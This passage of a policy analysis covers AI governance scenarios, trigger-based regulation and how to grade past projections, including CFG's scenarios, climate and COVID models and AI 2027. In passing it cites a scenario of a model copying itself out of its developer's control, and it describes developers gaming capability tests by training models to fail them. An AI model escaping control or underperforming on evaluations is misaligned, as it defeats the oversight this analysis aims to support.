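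CFG kept twenty options and called six very urgent, including a single European capital market, near-industry pay for AI experts in government, AI-based cyber defence and research on making models harder to misuse. Half of the twenty are not specific to AI, and few restrict anyone. The closest to a rule for developers is a proposal to promote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a worldwide baseline. Restrictions are rare partly because of the method, as CFG says it prioritised robust, politically feasible options over those that depend heavily on the scenario. That selection might have excluded developer audits, which in the invented example do almost nothing in the slow scenario but more than any other measure in the fast one.

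CFG wrote the scenarios, chose the options and supplied all the scorers, so the same blind spots could affect every stage. It describes options as "critical" or "valuable" in particular futures without estimating losses, so nobody can calculate regret from its results. CFG advises governments against picking among the options, because they work as a system. Europe would be adopting the whole system, but CFG scored the options one at a time and acknowledges that its framework does not capture how they depend on one another.

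CFG rates a publicly governed AI research centre, a "CERN for AI", as critical in the Diplomacy scenario, partly because Europe could not credibly mediate international agreements without technical expertise. But governments in that scenario have already begun to coordinate, so the rating doesn't measure whether the centre would make coordination more likely, which could be its greatest benefit. CFG writes that today's policy choices will shape which futures become possible, but its scorers took the five futures as given, like the fixed weights above. The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030 have a similar problem, because one of them already includes shared safety standards.

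CFG began building its scenarios with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict AI development above some threshold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways, and the team discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse because misuse mattered more for policy, not because it thought such futures unlikely. This makes the scenarios less suitable for testing restrictions on open models, because they include hardly any futures in which the restrictions would be a mistake.

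CFG's *The future of AI* also gives each of the five futures two endings. In one ending of Plateau, people have time to adapt to cheap and useful AI. In the other, a research group breaks the safeguards of a powerful open-weight model, and criminals use uncensored copies to attack small companies and local governments. User checks on hosted services would do little about those copies, so a single judgement for Plateau covers two very different results. The scenarios were written in April 2025, and in Plateau progress levels off by late 2026. Time horizons published in the first half of 2026 showed no sign of this, though a plateau could still come later.

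Language models can score far more combinations at lower cost. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) studied three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested remedies, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. The 31 suggestions for political manipulation can be combined in more than two billion ways. For each set the researchers tried, a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if the remedies were in force, and a model then rated how severe and widespread the harm still was.

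The researchers gave each set of remedies the score

$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D,$$

where $M$ is the reduction in harm, $C$ the cost as judged by the four researchers, and $D$ how much members of the public wanted the remedies. A genetic algorithm then searched for high scores. It starts with random sets, combines the better ones, makes occasional random changes and repeats until it stops finding improvements.

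| Weight on harm, cost and public support | Average number of remedies chosen | Average fall in severity (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

A single remedy thus produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement that eleven did. Perhaps most of the remedies add little to one another. A language model may also write a happier story whenever its instructions mention a policy. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Barnett and colleagues also stress that they measured perceived harm, not actual harm.

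The ratings are also weakly supported. In the larger set of human ratings used to develop the rating model, people barely agreed with one another, with a reliability of 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On a second set of 18 stories rated by 109 people, the model's severity scores had a correlation of 0.79 with theirs. But a model can match people's ratings of a story and still be wrong about what a law would do.

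The study also varied the weights but not the future scenario. A requirement for technology companies to be open about the data they collect, one remedy for political manipulation, appeared in 69% of the final sets, so it is fairly robust to disagreement about values. Nobody tested whether it would still help if AI progressed twice as fast. The method is better suited to drawing up a shortlist for people to examine, as Barnett and colleagues recommend.

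### Where written rules run out

A test can avoid scoring harm by checking whether people could get an answer from the rules. *Stress-testing university AI governance* does this for students and staff, holding written rules fixed while AI becomes more capable. It tests 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia against 15 scenarios, for a total of 75 cases. A case counts as governed only if there is either a clear rule or a named person who can decide it by stated criteria, with a procedure to follow and a route for review; a statement of principle cannot make up for a missing procedure.

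| What the AI system does | Cases with a complete route to a decision |
|---|---|
| Assists a person | 16 of 25 |
| Carries out a delegated task | 4 of 25 |
| Acts on standing authority | 0 of 25 |

Rules about assessment lasted longest. Four of the five universities could still deal with a student who delegated an assignment to AI, but none could deal with an AI system that attended a class or spoke for a student in an appeal. In 50 cases, the documents named someone responsible but were not clear enough about how that person should decide. Many user measures may have the same weakness, since they are designed for cases where a person is using the system and can answer for what it does.

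One researcher did all the coding, and a second might have judged some cases differently, but the fall from 16 to 0 is too steep for a few changed codes to remove. The public documents also leave out internal procedures and common sense. A dean faced with an AI agent in an appeal hearing would presumably act even without a rule, so the fall measures gaps in the documents rather than harm.

For developers, the corresponding documents are frontier safety policies, which set out what AI companies will do if a model shows dangerous abilities. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. The policies have triggers for particular hazards, such as biological or cyber risks, but not for cases that cut across them. One example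 is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself, so that nobody knows how serious the situation is.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan in advance, saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff could then find gaps, such as a plan that relies on a cloud provider to cut off a model when the provider's own plan doesn't include that step. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

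Mengesha makes a conceptual argument and did not test any company's policy against a scenario. The argument relies on comparisons with nuclear safety, epidemics and critical infrastructure, where incidents are easier to classify. The best experimental evidence it cites comes from games about climate change, in which players stopped cooperating when they were unsure where the dangerous threshold lay. AI companies are also unsure where the threshold lies, but they have far more at stake than the players and can talk to one another for years. Asking several companies to respond to the same three or four scenarios would show whether their plans are compatible and would take fairly little effort.

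### Turning failures into triggers

A government that knows under what conditions a measure fails can watch for them and prepare the next step. It can set triggers, which are observable events agreed in advance as signals to change the measure. The university documents were also weak on this, since none fully set out what should prompt a review and who would carry it out.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands developed a planning method of this kind, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, for managing water. The planner first asks how much change each action can withstand. If a flood defence can cope with a metre of sea-level rise, that limit is the same in every climate scenario, and only the date when the sea reaches it differs. New climate projections therefore change the timetable but not the whole plan. The planner draws the possible sequences of actions like lines on a metro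 map, showing where it is possible to switch between actions and which early choices rule out later ones.

The same approach would work for the invented measures:

| Measure in force | When it stops working | Invented trigger | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| User checks | Open models nearly match hosted ones | Open models less than six months behind in two successive tests | Test models before developers publish the weights |
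| Model tests before release | Laboratories rely on unreleased models | Unreleased models do a fifth of a developer's research | Test before internal use |
| Developer audits | Customers cause most of the harm | More than half of registered incidents involve customers | Inspect customer screening |

Waiting for a trigger before adding a measure can be better than adopting everything now, but only if the added measure starts in time. Suppose a government starts with model tests and adds audits when a trigger shows that the fast scenario has begun. If the audits start in time, the losses in the three scenarios are 18, 40 and 58, and the largest regret is 3. If they start too late, the loss in the fast scenario is 75 and the regret is 20, which is worse than the regret of 13 from adopting audits from the start.

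How early must the trigger be? If capability doubles every $d$ months, a trigger set at a fraction $f$ of the dangerous level gives a warning of

$$T = d \log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

months. With a doubling every four months, a trigger at a quarter of the dangerous level gives two doublings, or eight months. A law that takes twelve months to pass and enforce needs three doublings, so work on it must start at one eighth of the dangerous level. That will seem very early to most legislators, because the systems they can see at that point are nowhere near dangerous.

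The right fraction depends on a doubling time that may change:

| Doubling time | Warning from a trigger at one eighth | A law that takes twelve months arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | Three months late |
| 4 months | 12 months | Just in time |
| 8 months | 24 months | Twelve months early |

A government that fears being late more than being early should set the trigger for the fastest pace it considers plausible. For a three-month doubling, that means one sixteenth of the dangerous level. The trigger should also allow for delays in measurement. If testers examine models only every three months, up to three months can pass before anyone notices that a model has passed the trigger, so a law that takes twelve months needs fifteen months of warning. With a four-month doubling, that puts the trigger at about one thirteenth of the dangerous level. Testing only released models adds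 a further delay, equal to the time developers hold new models before releasing them.

Governments can also shorten the response time. If parliament passes the law now but leaves it dormant until an agency confirms the trigger, bringing it into force might take two months. Governments can then set the trigger at about 70% of the dangerous capability level. False alarms become rarer because there is less time for the trend to change, but there is also less room for error in estimating the dangerous level. If the true level is half what the experts thought, capability will already have passed it when the trigger fires.

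### Gaming a trigger

Anyone who would lose from a trigger has a reason to keep it from firing. Developers may keep training runs just below a compute threshold, and they could similarly avoid a capability trigger by postponing the test, choosing a version of the model that does badly on it, or training the model to fail the particular questions. They could also stop counting some of unreleased models' work as research. None of this requires lying, because if a rule counts "models in use", managers will find good reasons to call a model experimental.

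Officials and campaigners can game triggers too. An agency that would have to shut down a popular service may decide that the evidence is not yet conclusive. Campaigners who want the next measure to start early might report every minor fault as an incident.

Mengesha gives a related reason why companies resist precise triggers. Vague commitments leave managers free to decide later and preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Also, if triggers are set badly, false alarms damage their credibility and create pressure to relax them, while missed alarms let harm build up.

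Using several signals makes gaming harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a signal detects real danger 70% of the time and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe years. Three such signals, if independent, give these results:

| Rule | Detects real danger | False alarm in a safe year |
|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 97% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 78% | 3% |

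Requiring two out of three signals does better on both counts than relying on one. But the signals have to come from different sources, such as an outside test, a record of computing use and a register of incidents. If the developer supplies all three, it can influence them together, and the figures in the table no longer apply.

The agency can also reverse the burden of proof by acting on a fixed date unless a test shows that the model is safe, rather than waiting for a test to show danger. Delaying the test then hurts the developer. But the agency will sometimes restrict a harmless model because nobody has finished testing it, which may be acceptable for the most capable models but not for every start-up's product.

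### Anthropic's changed promise

A company that sets its own trigger can also change it. Anthropic had pledged to pause if it lacked safeguards, but in February 2026 it made that pledge conditional on having a significant lead. The trigger now depends on Anthropic's rivals as well as its own models and safeguards.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a lone pause achieves little if equally capable rivals carry on, and might even give the lead to a less careful company. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals before the change already allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another company had passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. Mengesha considers such an openly stated condition the right kind of mechanism, but points out that Anthropic used it to relax a commitment rather than to improve the response to danger.

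The new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest. In the invented scenarios, the danger is greatest when progress is fast, but a developer that believes a rival is two months behind would then have no commitment to stop. The lead is also hard to observe, because companies know little about one another's unreleased models. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether its lead was significant. It would help to define a significant lead. CFG, for example, counts a developer as a clear front-runner only if it is at least a year ahead, and by that standard a company with a four-month lead would not have to pause.

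An analyst who relied on the old pledge in a 2025 baseline should revise the baseline. When CFG built its scenarios, its early list of 25 factors included a leading company crossing one of its own safety thresholds without the required safeguards, and CFG noted that the company might find a way to continue. CFG left this factor out of its nine core questions because it expected the main effects to be on competition and the chance of a treaty. After February 2026, the "no measure" row for a close race should assume that Anthropic may continue without adequate safeguards. That assumption raises the loss without a measure and probably makes a legally binding audit look more valuable.

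Anthropic could still stop training despite its weaker promise, since it paused some of its training that summer. An analyst should give such pauses their own scenario and not count on them as a trigger.

Anthropic could also commit to pausing if two named competitors did the same, and the three companies could file matching commitments in a registry like Mengesha's. Each would then know it would not be pausing alone. Someone would still have to verify that all three had paused, and a fourth developer that had made no such commitment could continue.

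## Judging a projection after events have moved

An analyst might have projected AI incidents for 2027 on assumptions made in 2025, one of which was that Anthropic would keep its pledge to pause. That assumption failed when the pledge changed in February 2026. If the projection turns out wrong, the cause may be the changed pledge or a model that was bad from the start. Comparing the projection directly with events counts both against the analyst, which is unfair because the analyst assumed Anthropic would keep the pledge and did not predict it.

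But an analyst who can blame the condition for every miss can never be shown to be wrong, and a detailed condition usually fails somewhere. If it contains ten independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of holding, all ten hold only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The other 65% of the time, the analyst could blame a failed assumption for a miss, however poor the model was.

### Rerunning the model

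The remedy is to run the original model again with the conditions that actually occurred. Write $P$ for the published projection, $R$ for the rerun and $O$ for the observed outcome. Then

$$P - O = (P - R) + (R - O).$$

The error in a conditional projection can come from the condition not holding and from the model itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst projected 100 serious incidents of AI misuse on the assumption that parliament would not require identity checks. Parliament did require them, and 60 incidents occurred. When the analyst reruns the model with the checks included, it projects 70. The original projection was therefore 40 incidents too high, with 30 (100 minus 70) due to the condition and 10 (70 minus 60) due to the model.

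| Invented case | Projected | Observed | Rerun | Error from condition | Error from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the condition | 100 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| The excuse fails | 100 | 60 | 98 | 2 | 38 |
| A lucky hit | 100 | 98 | 70 | 30 | −28 |

The analyst in the last row would look excellent without a rerun, but the model gave 70 when it should have given 98 with the checks included. A fair evaluation therefore requires rerunning the projections that matched the outcome as well as those that missed it.

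The model's share also includes luck. If incidents happen independently and 70 are expected in a year, the actual count will typically differ by about 8 (the square root of 70). A gap of 10 in one year is therefore weak evidence against the model, but the same gap five years running would be much stronger evidence.

The analyst must not change the model during the rerun, because adjusting its equations to fit the new data can reduce the last bracket to zero. What the rerun should include also depends on what counted as part of the condition. If companies tightened their safeguards voluntarily and the published condition ruled that out, the rerun should include the tightening. If the model was supposed to predict how companies would respond and didn't predict the tightening, that is a model error, and the rerun must not correct it.

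When several assumptions fail, each one's share of the error can depend on the order in which the analyst corrects them. Suppose identity checks alone lower the result from 100 to 80, extra inspections alone lower it to 85, and both together lower it to 70. The checks account for 20 if the analyst adds them first, but only 15 if the inspections come first. The total is 30 either way, so it is safer to report the total and give each share as a range.

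### Seventeen climate projections

Old climate models are hard to rerun, but researchers can compare their published projections with observed temperatures. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) did this for 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001, using five temperature records. Each comparison started in the year of publication and stopped in 2017 or when the projection ended.

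They first compared the warming itself. They then corrected for forcing, the extra heating that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, by asking how much each model warmed for a given change in forcing:

$$\text{implied response} = F_{2x}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}.$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the change in temperature, $\Delta F$ is the change in forcing from human causes, and $F_{2x}$ is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. A model can pass this test even if its makers guessed future emissions badly.

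| Test | Consistent with observations | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 of 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming for a given change in forcing | 14 of 17 | 2 | 1 |

The correction did not improve every model's score. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than assuming no warming. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. A 1970 projection by Mitchell scored 0.91 for warming over time but only 0.41 after the correction. Like several models of its day, it ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made it too sensitive. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, as in the accidental match described above.

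Uncertainty also explains part of the rise from 10 to 14. A projection counts as consistent if the 95% range for its difference from observations includes zero, and for many of the models that range is wider on the second test because past forcing is uncertain.

The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen's team published in 1988 and that featured in testimony to Congress. The scenario his team considered perhaps the most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing. If warming is proportional to forcing, correcting the forcing cuts the overestimate to about 21% (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), so the scenario's forcing accounts for roughly 33 of the 54 percentage points. Some of the other 21 points arise because the models report air temperature everywhere, while the records use water temperature at sea. This difference makes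 modelled trends roughly 7% higher. The remaining overestimate is within the uncertainty of the observations.

The shortcut fails when forcing changes abruptly or levels off. In Hansen's lowest scenario, forcing barely rose after 2000, but the ocean would still have been warming in response to earlier heating, so the warming looks too large for the forcing. The same model passed the corrected test in the two higher scenarios and failed it in this one. A full rerun would have avoided the problem. The correction also starts from gases in the air rather than emissions, so it counts any error in estimating how much carbon dioxide forests and oceans absorb as part of the condition.

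### Matching Covid-19 scenarios to events

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub faced faster changes. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, evaluated the 14 rounds of projections that the hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios and four to nine modelling teams. They looked for the scenarios and weeks in which the assumptions had been closest to reality, instead of rerunning the models.

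The evaluators first removed every week after an unanticipated variant came to make up more than half of infections nationally, which eliminated 79 of 400 projection weeks. New variants overturned the assumptions in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The evaluators then compared each scenario's assumptions about vaccination and variants with later data and kept the closest scenario, or the closest two when the data could not separate them. This left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

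In those weeks, the hub's combined projection did better than its individual models but was still overconfident. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 79% of the time for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths, compared with only 40% to 42% for the typical individual model. Howerton and colleagues describe the combined coverage as "near target levels", which is generous, since outcomes fell outside the intervals about four times as often as they should have.

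The combined projection's errors were 39% to 58% smaller than those of a simple rule that cases, admissions and deaths would stay at their current level, but 41% to 104% larger than those of forecasts made four weeks ahead. The four-week forecasts could use much more recent data, while the projections benefited from evaluators choosing the best scenarios in hindsight. The projections identified only 24% of the periods in which the epidemic was growing, when hospitals most need a warning.

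Projections could be wrong even when a scenario's assumptions closely matched events. In two rounds in 2021, the scenarios assumed a range of transmissibility for the Delta variant that included most later estimates, yet the models missed the timing and size of the Delta wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour during a lull in early summer. If the scenarios had specified how people would behave, some of the error would be attributed to the scenario assumptions instead of the models.

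The evaluators also checked whether the matched scenarios had the smallest errors, as they should have if the models were good. This was true in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a projection based on less accurate assumptions scored at least as well, so some of the hub's successes were probably luck.

The evaluators could not tell which assumptions about distancing had been right, because nobody had good enough data on how far people complied with the rules. They also treated every retained week as equally valid, even though some matched reality better than others. They say that rerunning the models with updated assumptions might test them better, but they did not do this.

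The test also provides little evidence of how useful the projections were for the decisions they were meant to inform. An agency deciding whether to offer boosters needed to know the difference between a scenario with them and one without. Only one of those scenarios can happen, so even a perfect match with events tests only one of the two projections.

### Harm that never came

Part of the error in Hansen's projection came from halocarbons, a family of gases that includes the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in fridges and spray cans. CFCs also destroy the ozone that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light, and governments agreed to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The ozone layer did not collapse, and someone comparing that outcome with the earlier warnings could easily call the warnings a false alarm.

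"World avoided" studies test that accusation by modelling a world without the treaty. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Newman and colleagues assumed that use of the gases would have kept growing by 3% a year. In their simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065.

Researchers can't observe that world, but they can check whether the same model reproduces the real one. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) ran their model with the weather that actually occurred, using both regulated and unregulated emissions. The regulated run reproduced the observed ozone fairly well. In the unregulated run, the Antarctic ozone hole was about 40% larger by 2013, and an unusually cold Arctic winter in 2011 produced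 a hole there too.

The weakest part of such a study is usually its assumption about what people would have done without the policy. If use of the gases had grown 3% a year, it would have reached about 2.7 times its 1987 level by 2020, compared with about 1.4 times at 1% a year. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, so some reductions might have come without a treaty. A careful study should therefore give results for several growth rates.

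In the invented country, the warning deserves credit for the roughly 30 incidents that the identity checks prevented, which is the difference between the original projection and the rerun. Another 10 projected incidents also didn't happen, but we can't use the model to explain why, so it would be wrong to credit the checks for them.

A warning that prevented harm leaves different evidence from a mistaken one, because measurements show that people changed what was expected to cause the harm. For CFCs, those measurements come from the atmosphere. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. An analyst who relied on the official reports would have thought the projection's condition still held.

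The mechanism should also be supported by evidence independent of the projection. In 1987 scientists flew instruments into the Antarctic ozone hole and found that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. The outcome should then track the cause over time, or be worse in places that took no action. CFCs spread worldwide, so regions could not be compared, but ozone stopped declining at about the time that atmospheric chlorine stopped rising.

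The American swine flu warning of 1976 fails these tests. Officials feared a pandemic after an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix, and they vaccinated more than 40 million people. But the virus had stopped spreading months before the first injections, and there was no pandemic in countries that vaccinated hardly anybody, so the vaccinations can't have prevented one. Offering them may still have been reasonable on the evidence available that spring, but that is a separate question from whether the warning was correct.

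For AI misuse, the best evidence would probably be a record of attempts that the new checks blocked and incident numbers from similar countries without the checks. Neither is conclusive, because some of the blocked attempts would have failed anyway and some misusers may have moved to the comparison countries.

### Grading AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called their scenario a best guess and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy". The scenario has two endings, a slowdown and a race. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. They made many of their predictions specific enough to check, which few scenario writers do.

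The first full assessment was the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026. It expresses the result as a pace, so a grade of 50% would mean the real world was moving half as fast as the scenario. The measures included benchmark scores, time horizons, computing power, company finances and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the work of AI developers.

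| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall pace was about 65%, but that figure depends on how the graders combined the measures. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the graders averaged within categories first. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. Each of these methods is defensible, so it would have been better to choose one before the results were in.

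It also wasn't always clear what the scenario had predicted. The original graph of time horizons contained an error, and progress ran at 66% of the pace shown in that graph but 104% of the pace in a typical run of the underlying model. For uplift, the problem was that the AI Futures Project had since lowered its estimate of the early 2025 level. It conceded in a reply to readers that this arguably made the grade too harsh. Grading the growth in uplift separately from its starting level would have shown how much of the shortfall came from each.

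In its latest full regrade, in August 2026, the AI Futures Project put progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, events that the scenario placed at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would arrive after 28 months, in mid-2027. Progress may have sped up since February, but the February and August grades are not directly comparable. For the August grade, the group dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had scored poorly, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. It also estimated public and internal uplift separately.

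A grade for pace also leaves out predicted events that did not happen. By mid-2026 in the scenario, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects, and the leading American company has protected itself against top criminal hackers. The group acknowledged that the merger had apparently not happened and that the company's protection was doubtful. The error about the merger may matter more to a government planning its China policy than a benchmark reached four months late.

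The assessment changed again in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. This is only one measure, and the estimate behind it is uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues' own model had given such a large acceleration a probability below 4%, so the estimate counts against their model even though it may support the scenario.

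Lifland and colleagues then kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate and used them to make new forecasts. This is a reasonable way to update a forecast, but it doesn't test the model, because the runs were selected for their matching outcomes. A rerun, in the sense used here, would test the model by putting in the observed conditions and comparing its outcome with the actual one.

Naam came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He found that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* projects. He and METR looked at different companies and measured different things, so both could be right. The dispute will be easier to settle if more companies publish data on real work.

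A projection's grade also means little unless it is compared with the grades of other forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against 18 months of progress and found that most had expected slower progress than occurred. So a scenario that projected somewhat too much progress may still have been more accurate than most forecasts, though Todd did not score all of them on the same questions as *AI 2027*.

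### What the pauses do to the grade

The pauses of 2026 hardly affect the August grade. The group published it two days before OpenAI announced its two-week interruption. Even if all progress across the industry had stopped for those two weeks, excluding them from the roughly 16 months graded would raise a grade of 75% to only about 77%. OpenAI's later, wider pause could matter more to the next grade, but outsiders don't know how much progress it prevented or how much of that other companies made up.

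A long halt by all companies would be different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI advances at 75% of the scenario's pace whenever companies are training, and that all of them stop for six of the first 24 months. AI would then make 13.5 months of the scenario's progress in 24 months, or 56% of the scenario's pace. Of the 44-point shortfall, about 19 points would come from the halt and 25 from the technology advancing more slowly during training than the scenario projected.

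The choice between the two grades depends on what the forecasters claimed. In August the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, and admitted that it had not been clear about this before. Its supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for other kinds of slowdown, while some of the forecasters assumed they did not.

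In the example, 75% would be the fair grade for forecasts made after that announcement. *AI 2027* was a prediction of what would happen, so it should get 56%. Applying the new condition to it would excuse a miss after the fact. The graders should still publish the 75% next to the 56%, because the higher grade shows how well the authors understood the technology, and someone planning for a future without pauses needs to know that.

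### What to record at publication

Many of these difficulties come from poor records. Hausfather and colleagues had to read some of the old forcing figures off published graphs. Howerton and colleagues had to stop scoring in March 2023 because their source of data on cases and deaths closed. Shared tools can prevent some of these problems. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes standard software that several teams can use to run, combine and evaluate projections, so that each new project need not build its own.

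For the invented projection of 100 incidents, a sufficient record might look like this:

| What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Serious incidents during 2027 on the national register, as it stands on 1 March 2028 |
| Backup source | Police figures, if the register closes |
| Starting level | 90 incidents in 2026; score any later correction to this figure separately |
| Condition | Parliament does not require identity checks, and the agency inspects at least 40 companies |
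| When the condition fails | On the day a law on identity checks takes effect, or if inspections total fewer than 40 by 31 December |
| Left to the model | Companies' voluntary safeguards |
| Result | 100 incidents, with a 95% interval of 70 to 135, and the full set of model runs |
| Model | A dated copy of the code, data and settings, with a separate switch for each assumption |
| Projection with the measure | 70 incidents if identity checks apply all year |
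| Rival forecast | The same number as in 2026 |
| Scoring | A university team reruns the model in March 2028 and publishes the raw error and both of its parts |

The row for identity checks lets evaluators test the projection even if parliament changes the law. It also fixes the claimed effect of the measure before anyone knows how many incidents there will be. If the projection covers several outcomes, the analyst should state how much each one counts toward the overall grade.

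Companies and security agencies may be unwilling to publish their models. They could instead deposit a sealed copy with an auditor, who would do the rerun and publish only the results. The auditor should run the copy once when it is deposited to check that it reproduces the published 100, because the projection can't be scored this way in 2028 if nobody can run the file.
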